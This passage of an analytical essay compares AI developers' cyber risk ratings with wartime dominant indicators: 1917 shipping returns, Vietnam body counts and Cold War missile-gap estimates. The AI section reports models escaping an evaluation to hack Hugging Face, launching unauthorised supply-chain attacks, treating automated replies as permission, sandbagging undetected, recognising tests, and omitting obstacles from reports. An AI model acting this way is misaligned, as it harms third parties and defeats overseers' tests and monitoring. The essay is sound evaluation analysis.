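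A precautionary rating also removes one reason to run a trial, because a developer that has already added the safeguards is unlikely to act differently after seeing the results. Anthropic says it may spend less time establishing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place, and may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This is a reasonable way to use a safety budget, but it leaves the public with little new evidence about whether the growing number of models treated as dangerous actually are.

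Researchers could learn more from the same number of people in future trials by recording how far each participant gets. Hong and colleagues recommend this because someone who fails at the last step has shown more ability than someone who never started, yet both count as failures in the completion rate.

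## GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating and two tests of whether it stays within its task

Evaluators can test cyber capabilities more directly than biological ones. They can let a model attack real software on their own machines or break into a simulated company network, then base its rating on attacks it has carried out. OpenAI had such evidence in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level.

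### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating

OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A Critical model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

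On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The announcement gives no scores. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, before releasing the model, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra meets the Critical threshold. It had released earlier models on a similar "cannot rule out" basis in biology, without first reaching a firm conclusion.

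OpenAI cites Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which supplies the model with known flaws. The first condition for the Critical level concerns unknown flaws, so other results are more relevant. In OpenAI's fresh test on 20 recent flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

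This evidence doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires "many" critical systems. *Path to Astra* describes attacks on one browser and one operating system. (The launch post uses the plural for both but gives no number.) OpenAI apparently judged that a model able to defeat two well-protected products could defeat others, which seems reasonable for a rating meant to trigger safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its strongest cyber functions restricted. The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write working attacks, even to prove that a flaw exists. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. Separate classifiers add further protection. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt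 legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day as the launch post, opens with the Critical rating instead of benchmark results and contains no cyber score. It reports that Astra, when told to underperform in a test, can do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. This makes a low score less reassuring, though a high score is still good evidence of ability.

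### Five measures of Astra's lead

How far Astra is ahead of Sol depends heavily on the test:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in a browser engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent flaws in the same engine | 5.5% | 39.0% |
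| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | Take over part of a simulated company network | No successful runs | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Astra's lead over Sol looks small on ExploitBench, which Astra saturates. On the recent flaws, Astra scores seven times as high as Sol, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that the test's 300-turn limit held Sol back. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces the ratio to about 3.4.

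The CyScenarioBench scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. On Irregular's evasion tests, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. These scores suggest no change in one skill that real attackers need, but a reader who saw only the scenario scores would think Astra was twice as dangerous as Sol.

### Simulated networks without defenders

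The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, created Zero Energy, a simulated network known as a cyber range. AISI counts how many runs a model finishes on each range. An earlier range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, which are much narrower than a full attack.

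A long attack is harder to finish because one failed step can end it. If a model had an independent chance *s* of completing each step, it would finish all 32 with probability *s*³². It would finish 19% of its runs at 95% per step and 72% at 99%. The formula is only a rough guide because real models can retry a step or find another route, but a modest improvement in reliability can still turn occasional success into regular success. The jump from no successes for Sol to 11 out of 11 for Astra therefore doesn't show that Astra is vastly more skilled.

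The number of runs is also small. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, finished all 12 of its runs. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, but only on this network.

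GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the more striking time of the fastest run in its headline and gives the median further down. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The count of finished runs comes from a test that lacked much of what would protect a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion, no cloud login services and no real users. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI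 had intended.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The absence of such a team from the test matters a good deal, because GPT-6 Astra needed nearly two days for a typical run, which would have given watchful staff time to notice, and Irregular had found it no better than Sol at evasion.

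Other omissions make the result look less alarming than it should. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it thinks a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that a model can move through an unfamiliar, well-built network on its own, but weak evidence about how often an attack on a defended company would succeed.

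According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released version has stricter protections. Those protections lower the risk from ordinary customers, but the result still shows what an attacker who got past them could do.

### What a doubling time adds

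AISI also publishes estimates of how fast models' cyber capabilities are improving. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology summarised AISI's findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reporting that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI reported that the length had been doubling "every few months", that the pace had increased, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

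Task length grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. A doubling time can therefore help an organisation decide how quickly to improve its defences. But it does not measure the level a model has reached, so OpenAI could not have used it to determine whether Astra was Critical.

The rate also depends on how AISI runs the tests. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the ability it measures and how fast the leading models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which raises the same scoring problem that METR faced with Sol. The trend was of limited help even to AISI in predicting a particular result. According to Engadget, AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

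### Zero per cent and 29.2 per cent

A model that can break into computers may also attack targets it wasn't assigned. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then developed a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its assigned target. Its launch post reports that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

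On 28 September AISI published a result that seems to contradict this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, one that plants harmful code in software other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
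|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest problems from ExploitGym | Difficult simulated hacking challenges on which earlier attempts had failed |
| Forbidden target | Two services planted around the test | Public software on a simulated internet |
| What counts against the model | A substantial attack on a planted service | A completed supply-chain attack |
| Safeguards | No active production safeguards | Cyber classifiers off |
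| Version of Astra | Not specified | Pre-release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Safeguards are unlikely to explain the reversal, because they couldn't block the model in either test. The version of Astra might explain part of it, but OpenAI doesn't specify which version it used. The tasks and scoring rules are more promising explanations.

OpenAI's result depends on attacks the model tried, while AISI's headline figure counts attacks it completed. The AISI figure therefore combines how often a model starts a forbidden attack with how skilled it is at finishing one. Suppose Astra and Sol both started a forbidden attack in 40% of runs. If Astra completed 73% of its attacks and Sol 16%, their scores would be about 29% and 6%. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap in AISI's actual results, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity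 more often than the older models.

The tests also give the model different ways to go outside its task. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden target is part of the evaluation's own infrastructure, much as in the Hugging Face incident. In AISI's test, the model finds an apparently accidental internet connection. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match its own test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. A model could learn not to interfere with evaluation infrastructure and still interfere with other systems on the internet.

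The wording of the instructions had a large effect too. In earlier AISI results, included in the launch system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in scope. When AISI excluded internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The lower rate is only partly reassuring, since people often give unclear instructions.

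AISI had run into this problem in its own exercise with seven models and 122 runs, where some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, Sol took two of those actions. AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but had not explicitly told them how they could use the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed.

In the simulated test, Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra's behaviour looks better if one counts its requests for permission than if one counts the attacks that followed.

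Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified the environment as simulated, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger outside the laboratory. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had mistaken real systems for simulations before attacking.

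The two results are therefore compatible. OpenAI's 0% is evidence that Astra avoids one kind of cheating that Sol often attempted, while AISI's 29.2% is evidence that Astra may attack outside targets when it has a route to them and the instructions are vague. Neither figure estimates how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use.

### What the launch post left out

OpenAI has broader evidence on ordinary work. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and had an automatic monitor look for unauthorised or deceptive actions. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks with Astra (about 630 per million) and 73 with Sol. In a test of whether models respect barriers such as a denied login, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved than Sol, but not the impression of perfection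 that a 0% result creates.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* rightly criticizes the launch post for omitting the independent findings in the system card. OpenAI had AISI's early results when it called Astra its "most aligned model", but it published them only in the system card, which came out the same day. A customer who read the post would have concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, while someone who saw only AISI's result four weeks later would have concluded that the problem had become more than four times worse.

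OpenAI does not seem to have picked the most flattering comparison, however. It has published three values for Sol on its own test: 56% in *Path to Astra*, 48% in the launch post and 55.4% at maximum effort in the system card. The launch post's figure makes Astra's improvement look smaller than the other two would. Six days after the launch, OpenAI also expanded the system card's discussion of the alignment tests' limits. The card now says that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

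Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, was even more cautious. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning included statements that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI also suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report on AISI's findings, attributes the suspension to concern that safeguards might not stop unauthorised attacks in future models. It gives no test score for GPT-6.1 Astra.

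On 17 November OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical in cybersecurity. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of detecting that it was in a test. Zvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

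That argument is plausible, though it cannot be confirmed from the scores alone. Comparing GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on both scope tests would be more useful, because readers could see how bad a result has to be before OpenAI stops a launch.

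## Shipping figures in 1917 and body counts in Vietnam

Armed forces were judging complicated situations by one or two numbers long before AI developers did. The political scientist Scott Gartner (1997), in *Strategic assessment in war*, offers a theory of how they do it. In peacetime a military organisation settles on certain quantities by which it will judge a strategy. War then produces more information than anyone can absorb, so its leaders fall back on one central measure of performance, which Gartner calls the dominant indicator. It might be ships lost or ground taken. (Cold War analysts used missile counts in a similar way.)

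Leaders react less to the level of the indicator than to sudden changes in it. Suppose a navy loses 100 ships in one month, then 110, 120 and 130. Losses are rising by the same amount each month, so on Gartner's theory the navy will probably carry on as before. If it loses 100, 110, 130 and then 170, each increase is twice the last, and the theory predicts a change of strategy. A navy can therefore tolerate ruinous losses for a long time if they rise steadily.

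Different parts of a government may also watch different indicators, so one can believe a strategy is working while another believes it is failing. Gartner tests the theory on Britain's adoption of convoys in the First World War, its lack of response to German submarine packs in the Second, the American decision to de-escalate in Vietnam after the Tet Offensive, and President Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. He concludes that the theory predicts what happened better than two rival models, one based on organisations' standard behaviour and the other on reactions to the enemy.

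One difficulty is that wars produce so many numbers that a historian who knows a strategy changed can usually find one that jumped shortly before. The test is fair only if records show what the leaders were watching at the time. Daddis (2009) raises another difficulty in *No Sure Victory*, a study of how the US Army measured progress in Vietnam. He adopts Gartner's term "dominant indicator" but argues that the Army never managed to identify one.

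### Five thousand voyages a week

On 1 February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which its submarines sank merchant ships without warning. Britain imported much of its food and supplied armies overseas by sea. Every week the Admiralty, which ran the navy, published how many merchant ships had arrived at British ports, how many had sailed, and how many had been sunk by submarines and mines. *The Week's Haul*, a newspaper report cabled from London on 11 April, gives 2,406 arrivals and 2,367 sailings. The Germans had sunk 17 ships of more than 1,600 tons, two smaller ones and six fishing boats.

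The first two numbers were so large because the Admiralty, hoping to discourage the enemy, counted every call by coasters and short-sea traders of 300 tons and upwards, according to the official history, *Naval Operations* (Newbolt, 1931). A coaster that visited five ports in a week added five arrivals. The totals came to about 2,500 a week in each direction. According to the Ministry of Shipping, only 120 to 140 of the weekly arrivals were in the ocean trades, with about as many departures.

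The risk of a voyage in the week of 11 April depends on which of these totals goes into the calculation:

| Voyages counted | Number, both directions | Ships sunk | Loss per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the Admiralty's return | 4,773 | 19 | 0.4% |
| Ocean-going only | 240 to 280 | 17 | 6.1% to 7.1% |

The first method gives one sinking in about 250 voyages, and the second gives one in about 15. The difference grows when a ship sails repeatedly. A ship has a 95% chance of surviving six round trips if the loss rate is 0.4% per voyage, but only a 45% chance if it is 6.5%.

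Neither rate is exact. Some of the 17 large ships may have been on short routes, which would make the ocean rate too high. The Admiralty counted arrivals and sailings by ships of all nations but sinkings of British ships only, which makes the 0.4% too low. Sinkings also varied from week to week. Manawatu Herald's *U-Boat Blockade* (1917) gives four weekly returns from June, with losses of 15 to 27 large ships, or between 6% and 10% of about 260 weekly ocean voyages.

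The history blog Roads to the Great War (2022) gives a more frightening figure: 25 of every 100 steamers that left Britain in the spring of 1917 never came back. Losing a quarter of ships per round trip means losing about 13% each way, or about 35 large ships a week. That is twice the number in the April return and more than in any of the four June weeks, so the blog's figure probably describes the worst stretch of the campaign.

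Anyone who relied on the published returns could make only the first, reassuring calculation. The number of people it reassured is harder to establish. Hansard (1917), the record of Parliament, shows that by November some members thought the public was getting too optimistic an account. Houston said that underwriters knew of more sinkings than the Admiralty had reported, and he wanted people to understand why they had to save food. Commander Bellairs objected that the Admiralty left out badly damaged ships. Hansard also records that a week earlier he had asked for losses in tons instead of ships. The Admiralty's spokesman, Macnamara, insisted that the returns were correct and resented the suggestion that they encouraged complacency. Nobody in the November exchange questioned the total of arrivals and sailings, although it was the most misleading number in the return.

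### Too many ships to escort

A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together under armed escort. Britain had protected trade this way for centuries and still used convoys for its troop transports, but most merchant ships sailed alone.

The inflated totals made a general convoy system look hopeless. With 20 ships to a convoy, 5,000 voyages a week would require about 36 convoys a day. The 260 or so ocean voyages would require about two a day. Newbolt says a comprehensive ocean system needed at least 70 destroyers. The navy had 279 in home waters and could spare between 20 and 30 immediately. That left it about 40 short, but it would introduce convoys gradually over several months, and the United States might supply some of the rest. If the number of escorts had to rise in proportion to the published totals, the navy would have needed about 1,350 destroyers, nearly five times as many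 as it had in home waters.

Commander Reginald Henderson did most of the work of correcting the count, using the Ministry of Shipping's figures. Newbolt writes that the "supposed impossibility" of finding enough escorts came from miscounting the voyages. But his own history shows that the miscount was only part of the problem, since most of the navy's objections to convoys did not depend on the number of voyages.

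In November 1916 Admiral John Jellicoe, who soon became the navy's professional head, told ministers that convoys were too big a target and that merchant ships could not keep close enough together for a few destroyers to screen them. An Admiralty phamphlet of January 1917 advised against convoys wherever submarines might attack. When Jellicoe consulted merchant captains, they all agreed that they could not keep formation well enough and said they would rather sail alone. A convoy also has to travel at the speed of its slowest ship, and many ships arriving together could clog a port.

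Admiral Alexander Duff, who ran the anti-submarine division, also believed that a convoy was dangerous unless it had very many escorts relative to its number of ships. This assumption mattered as much as the number of voyages, because if every merchant ship needs its own destroyer, a navy with 20 or 30 to spare cannot protect even 130 arrivals a week.

Maurice Hankey, a senior official, answered many of these objections in a paper that Prime Minister David Lloyd George put to the admirals on 13 February. Hankey argued that merchant officers could learn to hold formation and that the navy could group ships by speed. He also pointed out that a submarine attacking a convoy would have to fight, whereas single ships on a known route were easy targets. The admirals accepted the principle but did not see where they would find the destroyers.

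### Did the corrected count change the policy?

The policy changed at the end of April, after several other changes. Colliers supplying northern France had been sailing in rough convoys since February. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, calls their losses negligible. Waters, who was a Naval Staff historian, adds that the Admiralty had named these convoys "controlled sailings" partly to mislead the enemy, then failed to recognise them as convoys itself. On 3 April a naval conference recommended convoys for trade with Scandinavia. Three days later the United States entered the war, which made American destroyers available and removed the doubt about assembling convoys in neutral American ports. Meanwhile, sinkings kept increasing.

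On 23 April Jellicoe was still telling the War Cabinet that convoys were under consideration and that the shortage of destroyers was a chief obstacle. Duff recommended convoys in a report three days later, according to Rickard's *26 April 1917* (2007). On 27 April Jellicoe (1917) telegraphed Washington that he was "organising a system of convoy for all inward & outward trade". The telegram's modern editors note that just the day before, he had argued that more patrols were the only solution.

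Lloyd George visited the Admiralty on 30 April 1917, according to Hankey in *Submarine Problem*, and people have argued ever since about who deserves credit for the convoy system. Waters credits the prime minister, who he says insisted on convoys against the Admiralty's opposition. In *The Convoy System*, a 1945 letter to The Spectator, Duff's widow called this half the truth. She quoted her husband's minute of 26 April, which recommended a comprehensive system, and said the War Cabinet had then tried to impose a partial one. Admiral Custance told a newspaper that a junior officer had convinced Lloyd George at a meeting where Jellicoe and Duff opposed the idea, which Jellicoe denied, according to *Convoys During War*. The military history site Weapons and Warfare concludes that no one can claim sole credit, but it gives a large share to Henderson and other young officers.

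The dates support the Admiralty on one point, since Duff and Jellicoe had both moved towards convoys before the visit. But they may have done so under pressure. Lloyd George had raised convoys in November, in February and again on 23 April, and the admirals knew what he wanted. Newbolt writes that the corrected count "no doubt assisted in some degree", which is probably fair. The new figures removed one strong argument against convoys at a time when the coal trade had weakened another and the Americans had eased a third.

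The episode fits Gartner's theory fairly well. Losses jumped in February, and within three months the navy had changed its strategy. The government also seems to have been watching more than one indicator. During March, Jellicoe's reports to the War Cabinet mostly described fights between submarines and single ships, while ministers worried about the shipping Britain was losing. But so much else happened in those three months that one cannot tell from this case whether the jump in losses was decisive.

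Waters reports that by November, 90% of ocean-going ships sailed in convoy. A minister quoted in Hansard's *Ocean Convoys* put the losses at between 1% and 2%. When questioned further, he said this was a percentage of voyages, so each ship was counted once per voyage. Even so, the rate was far below the 6% to 7% of early April.

Waters found another counting error in the records of the Second World War. When a submarine sank a ship that was sailing alone after its escort had left, the Naval Staff recorded it as a convoy loss. Suppose submarines sink 10 ships under escort, 10 whose escort has left and 40 that never had one. Correctly counted, 10 of the losses are convoy ships and 50 are unescorted. The Naval Staff's method gives 20 and 40, which makes convoys look much less useful than they are. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Admiralty, spotted the mistake and had it corrected for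 some months, but a scientific adviser later restored the old method. Waters blames the error for keeping ships out of convoys and causing thousands of deaths. He spent years arguing for convoys and openly despises the adviser, so his estimate of the damage deserves more caution than his explanation of the error.

### Why the Army counted bodies

Daddis writes that Allied commanders in Normandy in 1944 could judge their progress largely by the ground they had taken. American commanders in South Vietnam from 1965 could not use this measure because the war had no clear front lines, and the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, could leave an area when American troops arrived and return once the troops had gone.

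The US Army had faced a similar problem in Korea. History News Network traces the body count to the later years of that war, when the front had stopped moving and neither side could point to captured territory. *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1994) examines the two wars together. Daddis notes that armies had used casualties as a measure in earlier wars of attrition, including at Verdun in 1916.

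In February 1966 the American government gave General William Westmoreland, its commander in Vietnam, several goals for the year, including increasing the share of the population living in secure areas and wearing down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first. Measuring it required an estimate of enemy deaths, or as his intelligence chief put it, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

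The Washington Times (2009), in an opinion piece on measuring wars, explains the goal as reaching a "crossover point", at which the enemy loses more soldiers than it can replace. Supporters of the strategy expected a rational enemy to negotiate once it reached that point. The arithmetic is simple:

change in enemy strength = replacements − losses

The net change in enemy strength is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either can reverse its sign. Suppose the enemy adds 9,000 soldiers a month and loses 8,000, so its army grows by 1,000. If American units exaggerate the losses by 20%, headquarters will record 9,600 losses and conclude that the enemy is shrinking by 600 a month.

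Even a perfect count would not have rescued the strategy, because North Vietnam could send more men and communist units could limit their losses by avoiding battle. The Vietcong did this during Operation Attleboro, which began in September 1966 in Tay Ninh province, near the Cambodian border. American aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of explosives, and the artillery fired more than 14,000 rounds in a single day. The Army reported 1,016 casualties in the Vietcong's 9th Division, and the general in command was extremely satisfied. But after the first week of November the Vietcong had refused to fight. They withdrew towards Cambodia and came back once the Americans had gone, and their political organisation in the villages survived.

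### How the count grew

A unit normally reported the dead it found after a fight. Thick jungle made bodies hard to find, and two units could count the same one. The communists also took away their dead when they could. *Myth body counts were falsified*, a veteran's defence of the figures, says that units therefore estimated how many more they had "probably" killed. He concedes that some commanders may have reported confirmed and probable deaths as a single total, but he doubts this was general practice.

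Officers also had careers to think about. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts that Kinnard once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Vietcong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find. A commander under that pressure could either send his men to look for more of the enemy or inflate the number of dead he reported.

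Kinnard later asked other generals about it. According to War Room, a US Army War College publication, he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About 67% answered, as the publisher's description of Kinnard, in *The War Managers*, records, which comes to some 116 people. The survey found:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Body count | 61% chose "often inflated" |
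| Kill ratio (enemy deaths per American or allied death) | 55% called it a misleading way to estimate progress |
| Search and destroy, the tactic of hunting enemy units | 38% sound, 26% sound at first but not later, 32% not sound |

The first result has become harsher in the retelling. Kinnard's obituary quotes him as saying that 61% thought the count "grossly exaggerated", while Old Hickory's Weblog (2007), which reviews the survey, words it as "often inflated". We also don't know what the other third of the generals thought. If none of them agreed, the share of all the generals falls to 41%, and if all of them did, it rises to 74%. Even 41% is remarkable, since these generals were responsible for the reports.

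Some survey respondents added comments, which History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces. One wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died "on a body-counting mission". The second comment describes a worse effect than bad statistics, because it means units took risks to produce a number. We cannot tell from the survey how often this happened.

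Not every commander went along with the emphasis on body counts. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told HistoryNet that he didn't know his division's count and didn't much care.

### The case for counting, and the other measures

War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, argues that the totals were more accurate than their reputation suggests. The largest share of reported deaths came from bombing and artillery, where it says assessments were more conservative than those of small patrols. It puts the error at no more than 15% or 20%, based on what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses. Deaths that no American saw may have offset some of the false reports. This is a reasonable defence of the national total, but it does not make the count a fair way to compare two colonels. An error of 20% can also matter a great deal in a strategy that depends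 on a crossover point, as the example above shows.

Commanders also needed some way to tell whether the hundreds of thousands of soldiers sent to Vietnam were succeeding. Daddis thinks the body count made sense as a measure when fighting regular North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands. It was of little use for judging whether a village in the Mekong Delta was free of insurgents.

Daddis rejects the common claim that the Army tracked only body counts. Westmoreland's headquarters compiled monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports that covered enemy incidents, air sorties, lost weapons, the security of roads and bases, control of the population and much else. Daddis thinks the headquarters collected too much, analysed too little of it and rarely connected it to an agreed strategy. He writes that it "in a real sense, measured nothing". His account doesn't entirely refute Gartner's,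 because an organisation can collect dozens of statistics while its officers know that their promotion depends on one.

The most ambitious alternative was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military launched in 1967 to track pacification, the effort to bring security, economic development and local government to the countryside. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, describes a population database combined with monthly surveys. American advisers in the districts reported on individual hamlets, and a computer processed the answers. For one question, they reported whether a village had uncultivated farmland and whether poor security was the main reason. Travis (1990), in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, pairs the hamlet scores, which measured pacification, with the estimates of enemy troop strength, which measured attrition, the other half of Washington's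 policy.

The hamlet scores covered the political side of the war, which the body count missed, but they were controversial from the start. By May 1968 the Army had its own review, the Army Concept Team in Vietnam's *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). According to Hunt, in *New Directions*, the Nixon White House considered the findings vague and ambiguous and knew that people distrusted official claims based on them. An adviser can miscount bodies, but it is even harder to score a hamlet's loyalty, because a quiet hamlet may not be loyal.

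The generals disagreed about which measure should come first. General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland, thought the population's security was the right test. General Julian Ewell, who commanded a division and then a larger force under Abrams, defended the body count. Daddis says Abrams never revised the headquarters' measures to match his view.

The hamlet data had some value after the war. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them to study the killing of civilians and found that it depended on how firmly each side controlled an area. The monthly scores had been too ambiguous to convince the White House that the war was going well, but they were informative enough to reveal a pattern across thousands of hamlets.

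## Counting missiles in the Cold War

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. By November it had also launched the first two artificial satellites. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have several times as many ICBMs as the United States, a difference they called the "missile gap". The missile count became what Gartner calls a dominant indicator, but it was mostly a forecast, unlike a count of sunken ships.

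The forecast was wrong. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union in those years.

### Round numbers

The forecasts came from secret intelligence estimates, which the CIA prepared jointly with the State Department, the armed services and other agencies. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), written two months after the first satellite, forecast that the Soviets would have up to ten ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It estimated that they could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. A footnote explains that the analysts had "arbitrarily defined" ten missiles as a first capability and 500 as a substantial one.

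The following August, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* moved the dates back a little and kept the same three numbers. It added that analysts had picked 100 and 500 to illustrate what Soviet industry could do, not to estimate how many missiles the Soviets probably needed or would stockpile.

Politicians used the numbers without that warning. Senator Stuart Symington, a former head of the Air Force, copied the 10 and the 500 into a letter to President Eisenhower (*Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*). He complained that the CIA understated Soviet testing, and that even by the agency's figures, the Soviets would have a greatly superior force from 1960 to 1962 compared with "the actual program of the United States". He was comparing what the Soviets could build with what the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association blames this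 kind of comparison for most of the misunderstanding.

The administration made matters worse. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reports that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators the Soviets would lead in ICBMs in the early 1960s, perhaps by 3 to 1, days after insisting that there was no gap. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Estimating intentions was the better approach, but the result also suited an administration under attack for spending too little on defence. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, describes how Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

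### Who guessed high and who guessed low

In an estimate adopted in February 1960, analysts made missiles on launchers their central measure for the first time. Parkinson and Potter give the forecasts in that estimate and in the one of June 1961. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives those of August 1960. All the figures below are for Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961, except the 10 to 25, which is for September:

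| Date of estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | Agreed with the main figure |

According to Parkinson and Potter, the real number in mid-1961 was four, so the February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

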